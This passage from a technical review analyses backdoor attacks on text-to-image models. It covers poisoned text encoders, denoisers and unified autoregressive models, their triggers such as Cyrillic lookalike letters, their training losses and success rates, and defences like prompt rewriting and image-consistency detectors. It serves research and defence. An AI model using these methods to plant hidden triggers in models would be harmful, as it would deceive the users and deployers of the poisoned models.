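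The object result is harder to explain this way, because the backdoored CLIP-G replaced the dog every time even though the other two encoders were clean. The trigger's position may be part of the reason. In these tests the Cyrillic letter was always in the word "dog", so the clean encoders received a misspelled word and may have produced only a weak signal for a dog. For whole scenes, the trigger was in a random word, and the clean encoders could process the rest of the prompt normally.

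A prompt for a dog on a sofa, with the trigger placed in "sofa" instead, would test whether CLIP-G can still replace a dog that the other encoders recognise. The results are also somewhat uncertain because the classifier used to judge them was trained to detect the new object, so it could count a picture with both a cat and a dog as a success.

The pooled embedding may explain why both CLIP encoders were needed for styles, since they supply it together and it affects the whole picture. But poisoning an encoder normally changes both its per-token and pooled embeddings, so these results can't separate their effects. An experimenter could test this by combining the pooled embedding from a poisoned encoder with the per-token embeddings from a clean one, then doing the reverse.

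The 76 percent limit for actions may have little to do with the backdoor. Chen and colleagues suggest that relations between objects depend partly on how the denoiser arranges the picture. If so, the unaltered model would also sometimes fail when prompted directly for a boy kissing a dog, and an attack that works only through the text encoders would be unlikely to do better.

The CLIP scores support this. Pictures from the attacked model scored 22.97 against the target descriptions, and those from the unaltered model scored 23.18. The unaltered model was apparently given the target descriptions as prompts, since it also scored 30.61 on whole scenes, which is far too high for pictures of unrelated captions. The attack therefore seems to have worked about as well as a direct request, but a success rate for direct requests would be a better check.

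### Small adapters and small tests

The three encoders have 5,584 million weights in total. Chen and colleagues' method, Multi-Encoder Lightweight aTtacks (MELT), leaves these weights fixed and trains LoRA adapters on the smallest effective set of encoders. The adapters have 6.3 million weights for objects, 8.1 million for styles and actions, and 11.4 million for whole scenes, or 0.11 to 0.20 percent of the encoders' total.

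MELT did as well as training the full encoders, but the tests were too small to show which is better. The whole-scene and style tests used 50 captions, so each picture changes the success rate for a single target by about two percentage points. If the true success rate is 70 percent, a test with 50 pictures could easily give anything from 57 to 83 percent. The difference between 70 and 98 percent is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 76 and 77 percent is too small to be meaningful. Even 50 successes out of 50 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent.

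T5 seems to be the hardest encoder for an attacker to alter without side effects. For all four kinds of target, adding a poisoned T5 to any set of poisoned CLIP encoders raised FID by 0.3 to 1.3 points. These increases are small, and the paper gives two different FIDs (24.35 and 24.72) for what appears to be the same style attack. Still, FID rose in all 12 comparisons, which agrees with TWIST's test on FLUX.1, where editing T5 raised FID more than editing CLIP did in other models.

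The CLIP scores on clean prompts are less useful. The unaltered Stable Diffusion 3 scored only 15.03, about what Struppek and colleagues measured for unrelated pictures and texts. Something may have gone wrong in matching pictures to captions, so the score's stability after the attack is weak evidence that clean prompts still worked.

### Altering the encoder or the denoiser

Chen and colleagues also compared attacks on the encoder with attacks on the denoiser, using one object swap on two older models:

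| Method | Part altered | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues' attack | Text encoders | 99% | 98% |
| MELT | Text encoders | 100% | 100% |
| EvilEdit | Denoiser | 100% | 46% |
| Huang and colleagues' personalisation attack | Denoiser | 92% | 6% |

SDXL's denoiser can be backdoored, although these figures suggest that it resists attack. When other researchers used the semantic attack that retrains its key and value matrices, it worked more than 99 percent of the time. The low figures may come from settings that suited only the smaller model. The comparison lists 860 million trained weights for the personalisation attack on both models, which is the size of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net and much too small for SDXL's.

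Joint attention doesn't prevent a backdoor in the denoiser either. Hydra, which trains both networks, reached 94.7 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

An earlier study, *BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023), compared several stages within the same image models. The researchers wanted to slip advertising into pictures, so that a prompt containing "burger" would produce McDonald's branding, "coffee" Starbucks and "drink" Coca-Cola. They collected 1,376 branded photographs from the web and used 250 for each brand.

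Three separate attacks target the tokeniser, the text encoder and the denoiser (a U-Net). The tokeniser attack adds a rule to the software that inserts the brand's token IDs before, after or in place of the trigger word's, without changing any weights. The other two attacks retrain every layer of the encoder or the U-Net on the branded photographs.

| Image model | Unaltered | Tokeniser attacked | Encoder attacked | Denoiser attacked |
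|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (CLIP-L) | 14% | 47% | 88% | 76% |
| Kandinsky (CLIP-L) | 17% | 70% | 69% | 60% |
| DeepFloyd-IF (T5-XXL) | 22% | 88% | 71% | 67% |

The measure that Vice and colleagues used counts pictures as branded too readily. They had a CLIP model label each picture as the ordinary product, the branded product or something else. Judging from the increases they report, it found branding in up to about a fifth of the unaltered models' pictures. When they had another model write captions for the pictures instead, the brand's name appeared in at most 39 percent of the captions for any attack.

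No single stage was the most vulnerable in all three models. On DeepFloyd-IF, the tokeniser rule worked better than retraining either the encoder or the denoiser. Vice and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned these brands from its training data, so adding a brand's name to the prompt was enough. The encoder and denoiser attacks are hard to compare because their training lengths differed greatly. On Stable Diffusion, the encoder attack used 200 passes through the data and the denoiser attack used 10,000.

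What an attacker can add depends on which stage they tamper with. A tokeniser rule can only do what a user could do by typing different words, whereas a poisoned encoder can also produce embeddings that no words would give. Neither can add a logo the denoiser has never learned to draw.

### What happens when a user swaps a component?

Vice and colleagues didn't test how far success depends on the conditioning architecture, but a backdoor's location usually suggests the answer. Loading the same weights with the standard software removes a tokeniser rule, and restoring a clean copy of the text encoder removes a backdoor in that encoder. If the poisoned encoder is moved to another image model, the backdoor moves with it.

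All four models in the first table use CLIP-L, so a poisoned copy could spread widely, but its effect would depend on how each model uses the encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP-L as its only text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 combines it with two other encoders, and FLUX.1 uses it only for the pooled embedding.

The tests on Stable Diffusion 3 also indicate what would happen if a user replaced one of three poisoned encoders, since some of them combined one clean encoder with two poisoned ones. Replacing T5 would cut whole-scene success from about 98 to 70 percent, but the object swap would still work because CLIP-G can produce it alone. To remove the backdoors, a user would have to replace all three encoders.

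Restoring a clean text encoder doesn't disable a backdoor in the denoiser. BadT2I and EvilEdit both rely on the embeddings that a clean encoder gives the trigger. Replacing that encoder with a further-trained one might weaken these attacks by changing the embeddings. Attacks that split the backdoor between the encoder and the denoiser, such as the combinational attack by Jiang and colleagues, are more fragile because a clean encoder disables them.

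### When the text encoder is a large language model

Some newer diffusion models use a general-purpose language model to encode the prompt. HiDream-I1, for example, has four text encoders, one of which is a Llama model. None of the tests above used such an encoder.

The closest evidence for Llama comes from T5, which also learned from text alone. Researchers have planted backdoors through T5 in DeepFloyd-IF, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, so training an encoder without pictures does not prevent such backdoors. An attacker who can retrain a language model's weights could presumably use the same teacher-student method, but several findings may not carry over.

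The smallest effective sets of encoders apply only to Stable Diffusion 3. Adding an encoder changes how much each one contributes, and a model with a single language-model encoder has no clean encoder left to counteract the attack.

Rare characters might also work less well as triggers. English captions almost never contain a Cyrillic "о", but a language model trained on many languages has seen a lot of Cyrillic text and may already treat a lookalike in an English word as a misspelling. The attacker would then have to change how the model handles a more familiar character without harming prompts in Russian.

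Backdooring a large language model used as the text encoder may also take more compute than backdooring CLIP-L, which has a small fraction of the weights. Adapters would reduce the number of weights to train, but each training step would still have to run text through the whole model.

### Models that read and draw in one network

Unified autoregressive models have no separate text encoder or denoiser. They cut a picture into a grid of patches and represent each one by a number from a fixed list, so a picture becomes a sequence of tokens like a sentence. One transformer then predicts text and image tokens one after another:

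$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

In an autoregressive text-to-image model, the prompt comes first in the sequence, and each image token depends on the prompt and the image tokens generated before it. A user can't remove a backdoor from such a model by swapping the text encoder.

Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Token by Token, Compromised*, planted text-triggered backdoors in several of these models. In one version, where the attacker controls only the training data, the team mixed 100 poisoned pairs with 9,900 clean ones. The poisoned captions contained a trigger such as "proud", and the pictures contained a small addition, such as a rainbow flag on a poster.

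In the other version, the attacker trains the model. A frozen copy receives a prompt that names the target, and the copy in training receives the triggered prompt. At each of the $m$ image tokens, training brings the two sets of predicted probabilities closer together. The main term of the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} D_{KL}\big(p^*_j(\cdot \mid y_{tar})\,\Vert\,p_{\theta,j}(\cdot \mid y_{tr})\big)$$

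Here $p^*_j$ comes from the frozen copy, $p_{\theta,j}$ comes from the copy in training, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from the other. Half the time, both copies receive the clean prompt instead, to preserve normal behaviour. This method applies the idea behind the encoder attack to the model's output.

Braun and colleagues tested each backdoor on 1,000 prompts written by real users, with Google's Gemini 2.5 as the main judge:

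| Trigger | Target | What the attacker controls | Liquid | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek "ο" | Rainbow flag | Data | 69.6% | 80.0% |
| "proud" | Rainbow flag | Data | 61.6% | 86.0% |
| "freedom" | Anarchy symbol | Data | 58.5% | 74.6% |
| "smart" | Invented pear logo | Data | 34.4% | 40.4% |
| Greek "ο" | Smoking | Training | 81.1% | 40.4% |
| "cool" | Smoking | Training | 59.9% | 25.6% |
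| "tasty" | McDonald's branding | Training | 46.4% | 43.8% |

The targets appeared for at most 3.2 percent of clean prompts. Most success rates are well below those of the best attacks on Stable Diffusion, but the architecture may not be the reason, because a recognisable logo is a harder target than a cat. Human raters were sometimes stricter than Gemini. They clearly saw the rainbow flag in 67 percent of Janus-Pro's pictures for "proud", while Gemini detected it in 86 percent.

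Across all the Liquid and Janus-Pro tests, the Greek letter trigger succeeded 57.8 percent of the time and ordinary word triggers 52.5 percent. Rare characters therefore had only a small advantage in these models, both of which build on pretrained language models.

Success varied much more between models. On Emu3, poisoned data put the rainbow flag in 17.4 percent of the pictures and the anarchy symbol in 13.2 percent. On Anole, another unified model, the success rate never exceeded 18.7 percent for any target, even when the attacker controlled training. Results from Liquid or Janus-Pro therefore don't generalize to all unified models.

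Braun and colleagues also checked how often the unaltered models drew a target when asked for it by name. The action tests on Stable Diffusion 3 lacked this comparison. The unaltered Liquid model drew recognisable smoking scenes 57.5 percent of the time when asked, compared with 81.1 percent after the attack with the Greek letter. A backdoored unified model can thus produce a target more reliably than the clean model, because training changes the same network that draws the picture.

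Sharing weights between tasks can also spread the damage. Liquid uses the same weights to generate images and to answer questions about them. After attacks in which the attacker controlled training, its score on a test of recognizing objects in photographs fell from 79.3 percent to between 69.8 and 73.2 percent. Janus-Pro keeps the two tasks more separate, and its score hardly changed.

The attack can also use a unified model's ability to continue with text after it finishes a picture. Braun and colleagues trained the models to follow a picture containing the target with a matching message, such as an advertising link. With the trigger word "proud", Janus-Pro produced both the flag and the message 90.3 percent of the time. When they linked the message to the trigger word instead of the picture, the rate fell to 22.7 percent, probably because so many image tokens came between the trigger and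 the text.

The anarchy symbol had itself become a trigger for the poisoned Janus-Pro, which wrote the attacker's message for 84 percent of 300 new images containing the symbol, without any trigger word. For backdoors that use text and image triggers together, *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) points out that tests usually report one overall success rate, which does not show how much each trigger contributes.

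The trigger can come earlier in a conversation than the request for a picture. In *The Poisoned Conversation* (2026), Braun, Grebe and colleagues describe an attack on unified models that generate images by diffusion. A user mentions something private, such as their finances or political beliefs, and later asks for an unrelated picture in the same chat. The poisoned model adds an invisible mark to that picture, and an attacker who obtains the picture can use the mark to recover what the user disclosed.

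## Do backdoored models stay normal on clean prompts, and how is success measured?

Most papers that introduce a backdoor report that the altered model still handles clean prompts normally. The evidence is usually FID over thousands of captions, the mean CLIP score, or the mean similarity between embeddings from the clean and altered encoders. These averages are informative about typical prompts but much less informative about the few prompts that resemble the trigger or the target.

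### How an average hides damage

Struppek and colleagues compared embeddings on 10,000 captions and computed FID on another 10,000. Imagine a test set of that size in which 100 captions ask for black-and-white photographs. In this invented example, every picture has a CLIP score of 0.30 before the attack. Afterwards, the 100 black-and-white prompts score 0.20 and the rest stay the same:

$$\frac{9{,}900 \times 0.30 + 100 \times 0.20}{10{,}000} = 0.299$$

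The average score falls by only a third of one percent, even though the related prompts lose a third of their score. Averaging hides drops in embedding similarity too. If 9,900 prompts have a similarity of 0.99 and 100 have 0.60, the average is 0.9861, which rounds to 0.99.

FID dilutes the damage too. If the image features for the 100 prompts move by a vector $v$ on average, the mean over all the pictures moves by only $0.01v$. Write $d=\mu_g-\mu_r$ for the original gap between generated and real pictures. The first term of FID then changes by

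$$0.02\,(d\cdot v) + 0.0001\,\lVert v\rVert^2$$

The dot product can be negative, so damage can lower this term and make the model look better. FID also doesn't depend on the prompts, so shuffling all 10,000 pictures among the captions would not change the score.

Small test sets can also miss captions related to the target. Chen, Jeong and colleagues conclude, partly from CLIP scores on 50 captions, that their attacks leave normal behaviour unaffected. If one caption in 100 is related to the target, a random sample of 50 will contain no related captions about 60 percent of the time.

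A good average score can miss unintended activations, as in the semantic attack by Chen, Jiang and colleagues. Their backdoored model had a slightly better FID than the clean one (23.83 compared with 24.49), but 17.8 percent of prompts that lacked only the trigger's scene still activated the backdoor.

Another measure, LPIPS, estimates how different two pictures look, with 0 meaning identical. It is used to compare the pictures that the clean and altered models generate from the same clean prompt and starting noise. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested VillanDiffusion, LPIPS was 0.67, the highest of the seven attacks they compared. Yet FID was 24.48, against 24.49 for the clean model, and the CLIP score on clean prompts also changed by only 0.01. The altered model evidently generated quite different pictures that fitted their prompts about equally well on average. LPIPS can therefore detect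 changes that FID misses, but a high LPIPS doesn't necessarily mean the pictures are worse.

### Drift in prompts without a trigger

In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) tested prompts close to the backdoor's target. Their main example is the target attribute attack on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the trigger is "6" and the target is a black-and-white photo. The attack damaged the model's response to a direct request for the target style. When they entered "a black and white photo of a cat", without the trigger, the backdoored model drew the cat in colour.

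To measure this, they combined 20 subjects, such as a woman, a car and a lake, with six phrases, such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo", to make 120 prompts related to the target. They also used 120 control prompts with the same subjects and neutral wording.

For each prompt $x$, they compared the embeddings from the clean and backdoored encoders:

$$\text{SDS}(x) = 1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\,f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

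This semantic drift score is 0 if the two embeddings point the same way. They then generated a picture with each model from the same random seed and subtracted the CLIP scores:

$$\Delta s(x)=s(x,I_{\text{bd}})-s(x,I_{\text{clean}})$$

An unaltered CLIP model computed both scores. A negative result means that the backdoored model's picture matched the prompt less well.

| Attack and target | Average drift of related prompts, relative to controls | Match between picture and prompt |
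|---|---|---|
| Text encoder, black-and-white photo | 9.43 times | Worse for related prompts |
| Text encoder, blurry photo | 3.17 times | – |
| Text encoder, dog | 1.50 times | No significant difference |
| Textual Inversion, black-and-white photo | – | Almost unchanged, with a few poor results |
| 100 mislabelled pet pictures, cat | Higher, no ratio given | Worse for related prompts |

Chen and Zhu call the setting in the last row Nightshade, although their training pictures had false captions, as in the simpler mislabelling attack. The poisoned word was "dog", but prompts about cats also got worse, similar to the spread to related words after data poisoning.

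They also tested Noisy Alignment, an attack on an image encoder that learns without captions. With a lorikeet as the target, pictures of other birds drifted slightly more than pictures of lorikeets, and unrelated pictures drifted less. The attack involves neither prompts nor image generation, so this result supports only the idea that drift tends to concentrate around a target.

The black-and-white result is the strongest. The CLIP score fell by as much as 0.10, which Chen and Zhu give as a drop of 33.4 percent, while the scores for control prompts barely changed. A t-test between the two groups gave $t=-3.61$ and $p<0.001$, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But 33.4 percent is the largest drop, not the average. If the test used all 120 prompts in each group, this $t$ value implies that the averages differed by a little under half a standard deviation. Many black-and-white prompts must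 have scored about as well as the controls.

For the dog backdoor, the comparison gave $t=0.21$ and $p=0.83$. Chen and Zhu nevertheless describe severe failures among the worst prompts, based on this table of changes in CLIP score:

| Point in the distribution | Related to dogs | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | −0.0185 | −0.0126 |
| Worst 5% | −0.0261 | −0.0229 |
| Worst 1% | −0.0415 | −0.0423 |

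These figures don't support such a strong claim. The gap is small at 5 percent and slightly reversed at 1 percent, where one or two prompts out of 120 would determine the result.

The drift is visible in sample pictures for black-and-white photographs, but for dogs the evidence is almost entirely in the embeddings. In one set of samples, prompts for a woman reading a book in various black-and-white styles produced coloured or cartoon-like images. Chen and Zhu don't report how many of the 120 prompts lost the requested style, though that count would be easier to interpret than a CLIP score.

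### Why damage might collect near the target

Chen and Zhu explain the pattern with a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how quickly an output changes as the input moves in different directions. They define the drift of a prompt as a vector:

$$\Delta f(x)=f_{\text{bd}}(x)-f_{\text{clean}}(x)$$

Let $x_0$ be a prompt at the target, such as "a black and white photo of a cat", and let $x_0+\delta$ be a close neighbour, such as "a grayscale photo of a cat". Multiplying the Jacobian by the step between the two prompts gives roughly the difference between their drifts:

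$$J_\Delta(x_0)\,\delta \approx \Delta f(x_0+\delta)-\Delta f(x_0)$$

A large Jacobian means the drift changes quickly with distance from the target prompt. To illustrate with invented single numbers instead of vectors, suppose the target drifts by 0.02 and its neighbour is 0.3 away. The neighbour drifts by 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.17 if the Jacobian is 0.5, and by 0.035 if it is 0.05.

Chen and Zhu argue that the attack's two losses together barely move the target, and that the distortion appears in the prompts around it.

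Prompts change in whole words, so the researchers estimated the sensitivity from small changes of wording. For $M$ neighbours $x_i$ of a prompt $x_0$, they computed

$$g(x_0)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\lVert\Delta f(x_i)-\Delta f(x_0)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_{\text{clean}}(x_i)-f_{\text{clean}}(x_0)\rVert_2+\varepsilon}$$

The numerator is the difference in drift, the denominator is the distance between the prompts in the clean encoder, and the small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Black-and-white prompts had higher values than controls, and more of the variation in their drift lay along two directions. For the dog backdoor, the changes inside the encoder spread over more directions. This might be why styles are more fragile, since many prompts share whatever direction encodes "black and white" and one change can affect all of them.

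The explanation is plausible, but the sensitivity measure may exaggerate the difference. The list of black-and-white phrases includes both "black and white photo" and "black-and-white photo". The clean encoder probably places these nearly identical phrases close together, and dividing by that small distance produces a large ratio. The control phrases, such as "portrait photo" and "studio photo", differ more in meaning. Running the same calculation on an encoder fine-tuned without a backdoor would show how much this matters.

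Another, simpler cause may be that the utility loss in the encoder attack is an average over ordinary captions. If few of those captions mention grayscale photographs, errors on such prompts add little to the loss, and training does little to correct them.

### How far the claim of preserved behaviour holds

The two sets of results are compatible. Struppek and colleagues showed that an altered encoder processes ordinary captions almost as before, and the control prompts in the drift study gave similar results. Chen and Zhu showed that the same kind of attack can damage prompts related to a style target, which the earlier tests had barely covered. A user who mostly asks for colour photographs would probably notice nothing, but the damage might be noticeable to someone who often asks for black-and-white ones.

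Some of this damage might come from ordinary fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. Chen and Zhu also fine-tuned an encoder without a backdoor, but they report its CLIP changes on general prompts, not black-and-white ones.

The result also doesn't extend to every attack. Textual Inversion didn't affect most black-and-white prompts, as expected, because it only adds a vocabulary entry. Chen and Zhu didn't test attacks on the denoiser, such as BadT2I and EvilEdit, so the claim that those attacks preserve behaviour near the target remains mostly untested.

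### Success rates depend on the judge

The attack success rate looks simpler than these measures, but it depends on who decides what counts as a success. Struppek and colleagues avoided it as their main measure because they thought a single rate couldn't easily describe what a backdoored image model does. Later papers use very different judges and test sets:

| Study | How it decides | Test with triggered prompts |
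|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | CLIP score against the target text, no success rate | 100 captions per backdoor |
| EvilEdit | Image classifier chooses one label | One prompt, 1,000 pictures |
| Chen, Jeong and colleagues, styles | CLIP classifier trained for each style | 50 captions |
| Chen, Jeong and colleagues, whole scenes | BLIP answers a yes/no question | 50 captions |
| Naseh and colleagues | LLaVA checks for the added detail | 300 prompts, 20 pictures each |
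| Hydra | People, or a CLIP score above a cut-off | 100 pictures per model for the human scores |
| Braun and colleagues | Mainly Gemini 2.5 | 1,000 prompts |

The wording of a yes/no question can make the test easier to pass. To check for actions, Chen, Jeong and colleagues asked the vision-language model BLIP questions such as whether the people in the picture were touching the animal. They didn't specify the kind of person or animal, so that recognition errors wouldn't affect the result. A picture of a man touching a horse could therefore pass even if the prompt had asked for a boy and a dog.

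A CLIP cut-off has a similar weakness, because raising or lowering it changes the success rate without changing any pictures.

Suppose a backdoor really succeeds in a share $p$ of pictures. If the judge recognises a share $a$ of the successes and wrongly accepts a share $b$ of the failures, the reported rate is

$$\text{ASR}=ap+b(1-p)$$

With a true rate of 40 percent, a judge with $a=0.95$ and $b=0.05$ reports 41 percent. A lenient judge with $b=0.30$ reports 56 percent, and a strict one with $a=0.60$ and $b=0.02$ reports 25 percent. These numbers are invented, but published results for the same attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 vary by at least as much:

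| Attack | Lin and colleagues, GPT-4o | Chen, Jiang and colleagues | Chen, Jeong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder attack by Struppek and colleagues | 96.8% | 97.6% | 99% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DreamBooth | 51.3% | 74.5% | 92% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 53.6% | – |

Chen, Jiang and colleagues label the DreamBooth result only "Personalization", but the attack changed clean pictures far more than Textual Inversion should. The three groups also used different prompts, and probably different targets, so the gap can't be due to the judge alone. Only the encoder attack scored about the same in all three.

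### The same attacks under one protocol

Lin and colleagues built BackdoorDM to make such comparisons fairer. For the object swap, they attacked Stable Diffusion 1.5 with five methods, each meant to turn a dog into a cat, then evaluated the pictures in several ways using GPT-4o and a vision transformer (ViT). The ViT, a single-label image classifier, produced the low figure for BadT2I's object swap.

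| Attack | Cat present, ViT | Cat present, GPT-4o | Rest of prompt kept | CLIP score with target text | Clean prompts correct, GPT-4o | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target prompt attack | 95.4% | 96.8% | 5.5% | 23.88 | 83.4% | 19.25 | 0.17 |
| Textual Inversion | 76.3% | 88.7% | 30.3% | 19.82 | 84.3% | 18.44 | 0.01 |
| EvilEdit | 37.1% | 61.1% | 85.3% | 26.68 | 83.0% | 17.67 | 0.18 |
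| DreamBooth | 43.3% | 51.3% | 60.2% | 21.72 | 70.9% | 38.25 | 0.59 |
| BadT2I | 24.8% | 40.3% | 82.2% | 24.90 | 83.9% | 17.95 | 0.21 |

The ranking of attacks depends on which model evaluates the images. DreamBooth scores higher than EvilEdit with the ViT, but EvilEdit scores almost ten percentage points higher with GPT-4o. Attacks that discard the scene probably score better with the ViT because a picture containing only a cat is easy to label, while a picture of a cat on a sofa beside a person could receive another label.

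The CLIP score ranks the methods in yet another order. BadT2I produced the fewest cats but comes second, while Textual Inversion comes last despite producing many. The target text describes the whole scene, so a picture can score higher for a correct sofa as well as for a correct cat.

The column for the rest of the prompt is also easy to misread because it includes pictures in which the attack failed, so a backdoor that did nothing would preserve nearly all of it. When Lin and colleagues moved BadT2I's object swap to Stable Diffusion 2.0, its success rate fell from 40.3 to 8.3 percent, while the share of the prompt it preserved rose to 92 percent.

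The table has no row for the unaltered model, but Textual Inversion can roughly take its place because its pictures for clean prompts were almost identical to that model's. Compared with Textual Inversion, DreamBooth did serious damage, and the other three attacks had little effect on average. The table has no separate results for prompts close to the target, so the benchmark could miss the kind of damage that Chen and Zhu found.

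The common protocol also helps explain EvilEdit's conflicting results. Lin and colleagues used varied captions from MS-COCO, and their result of 61.1 percent falls between the earlier high and low figures. This supports the idea that EvilEdit works less well outside a fixed sentence template.

Prompt choice may have mattered even more for BiBadDiff, an attack that pairs poisoned pictures with false captions and does not change the training procedure. Its inventors tested it with simple prompts of the form "A photo of a" followed by a class name. When Lin and colleagues used more complex captions, only 34.1 percent of pictures contained the target patch. But the altered model got only 19.5 percent of the content right for clean prompts and had an FID of 105.20, so the training had damaged the whole model. That damage may explain the low success rate as much as the harder prompts do.

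The attacks were tested under one protocol but kept their own triggers, such as "beautiful dog" for EvilEdit and an invisible space for BadT2I. They also used different amounts of data, ranging from no examples for EvilEdit to 25,600 poisoned captions for the target prompt attack.

The results may also depend on settings chosen for Stable Diffusion 1.5. All eight text-triggered attacks in the comparison had lower success rates on version 2.0, as measured by GPT-4o. DreamBooth fell from 51.3 to 4.4 percent, but the two style attacks fell by less than two points. Lin and colleagues suggest that version 2.0 is more robust because it was trained on more diverse data, but the settings could have caused some of the decline. The comparison may also contain a copying error, because BadT2I's patch attack and Textual Inversion have the same success rate on version 2.0 (67.7 percent) and the same score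 for the rest of the prompt (67.09 percent).

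## How well can these backdoors be detected and removed?

The defences a person can use depend on their access to the image model. Someone using it through a website can change the prompt and look at the picture but can't inspect the model, while someone who downloads it can also follow its calculations and alter its weights.

Most detectors judge one prompt at a time. They can miss a backdoor completely until someone enters the trigger.

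### Changing the prompt

The simplest defence replaces unusual characters before the prompt reaches the tokeniser. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* uses a dictionary to map lookalikes to the 52 upper- and lower-case English letters. Changing a Cyrillic "о" to a Latin "o" removes the trigger and adds almost no overhead.

This character normalisation misses any lookalike that isn't in the dictionary, and a zero-width space needs its own rule because it has no Latin counterpart. It does not stop triggers based on ordinary words, sentence structure or meaning. It would also garble prompts in Russian or Greek, so a service with users in those languages would have to apply it only to words that mix alphabets.

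The same paper adds random edits after the dictionary step. The software replaces some words with synonyms or translations, then deletes, inserts or swaps letters. "White cat" might become "white gato". The researchers tested the whole procedure on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Attack | Trigger | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder attack by Struppek and colleagues | Two lookalike characters | 100% | 0% |
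| Textual Inversion | "beautiful car" or "[V]" | 100% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | 100% | 30% |

Random edits can also change the meaning of a prompt, for example by turning "cat" into "car" or "pen" into "pan". *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested the edits against EvilEdit with the trigger "mb pen". The backdoor still worked 32 percent of the time, and FID was 85.11, compared with 12.05 for the same model with no defence.

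Gentler rewording worked even less well in that test. Replacing words with synonyms left the attack's success rate at 100 percent, and paraphrasing with a language model left it at 99 percent. Chew and colleagues explain this by showing that a backdoor's effects can spread to words with similar meanings. In a model with a backdoor that makes "beautiful cat" produce a zebra, the prompt "pretty neko" (neko is Japanese for cat) also produced one.

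According to EvilEdit's formula, the backdoor should spread to similar phrases that the attacker didn't protect. The attacker in this case presumably didn't think to protect "pretty neko".

PEPPER uses GPT-4.1 to rewrite the prompt so that it describes something that looks the same, but in words with quite different meanings. For example, "latte" might become "beige beverage". GPT-4.1 also adds small details to lengthen the prompt, because several attacks weaken in long prompts. Chew and colleagues explain this through cross-attention. If $M$ tokens shared the attention equally, the trigger would get $1/M$ of it, so adding tokens would reduce its share. This is only a rough guide, since tokens rarely share attention equally and Stable Diffusion pads every short prompt to the same length.

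They tested short prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by the trigger, and long ones made from 100 MS-COCO captions. GPT-4o judged the pictures:

| Attack | Trigger | Short prompt | Short prompt, PEPPER | Long prompt | Long prompt, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder attack | Armenian lookalike for "o" | 99% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| Textual Inversion | "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
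| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | 100% | 21% | 5% | 5% |
| EvilEdit | "mb pen" | 100% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| VillanDiffusion | "[V]" | 97% | 8% | 41% | 12% |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 100% | 100% | 97% | 73% |

EvilEdit barely worked in long prompts even without PEPPER, so the long-prompt results are not evidence that the defence works. They support the earlier finding that EvilEdit works best in simple sentence patterns.

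PEPPER stopped the encoder attack and Textual Inversion completely in these tests, but not every attack on the denoiser. An encoder attack usually ties the backdoor to one token, and its utility loss keeps the embeddings of other text almost unchanged. Once PEPPER rewrites the prompt without that token, the encoder produces nearly normal embeddings, and the clean denoiser generates the correct image from them. Textual Inversion is just as easy to avoid, because its trigger has to match exactly.

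An altered denoiser can respond to a whole region of the embedding space. The clean encoder gives related phrases similar embeddings, so a rewritten prompt has to differ enough from the original for its embedding to fall outside that region. In one published example, GPT-4.1 rewrote "latte coffee" as a cup of caramel-coloured steamed milk, which may still be similar enough to trigger the backdoor. VillanDiffusion's training captions describe faces, so they probably included no examples of other milky drinks paired with normal images.

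Rewriting a prompt to move it further from the trigger also moves it further from what the user typed. PEPPER raised FID on clean captions by about 8 to 10 points in the long-prompt tests. Chew and colleagues call the change slight and attribute it to style, but FID doesn't measure whether a picture fits the request, and some of the rewrites plainly changed the request. A "beautiful car" became a "metallic chariot", and a stone tower became a granite pillar. In the prompt "a photo of sks", "sks" was used as a meaningless trigger, but GPT-4.1 apparently interpreted it as the name of a rifle, and its rewrite described a collection of rifles on a workbench. Such rewrites would be of little use to someone who had chosen each word with care, or who wanted a particular person or product.

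Qwen3-8B, a small language model that anyone can download, gave similar protection, so a user could run this defence without sending prompts to an outside company.

### Checking the pictures

UFID, a 2025 method by Guan and others, makes small changes to a prompt, generates a picture from each version and measures how similar the pictures are. If the prompt contains the trigger and the backdoor's target is one fixed picture, the results will all look alike, while pictures from clean prompts should vary more. The difference is much smaller when the backdoor only swaps an object or adds a style.

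*BlackMirror* instead compares the picture with the prompt. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture several times, and the detector keeps only those that appear in at least half of these lists. If a prompt for a dog under an umbrella produces a cat under an umbrella, the umbrella matches, the cat is extra and the dog is missing.

Image models often add or omit things without a backdoor. When the researchers stopped after this first step, the detector flagged 93 percent of clean prompts on average. It therefore has a second step, which randomly removes matching objects such as the umbrella from the prompt and generates new pictures, five by default. A backdoor should keep producing the cat, while an accidental addition should come and go. If the vision-language model gives probability $p_i$ that picture $i$ contains the extra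 object, the object's score is

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

For a missing object, the detector uses $1-p_i$ instead of $p_i$. It flags the prompt if the highest score exceeds 0.999. It runs similar checks for added patches and styles.

The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5. "Detected" is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of clean prompts that it flagged:

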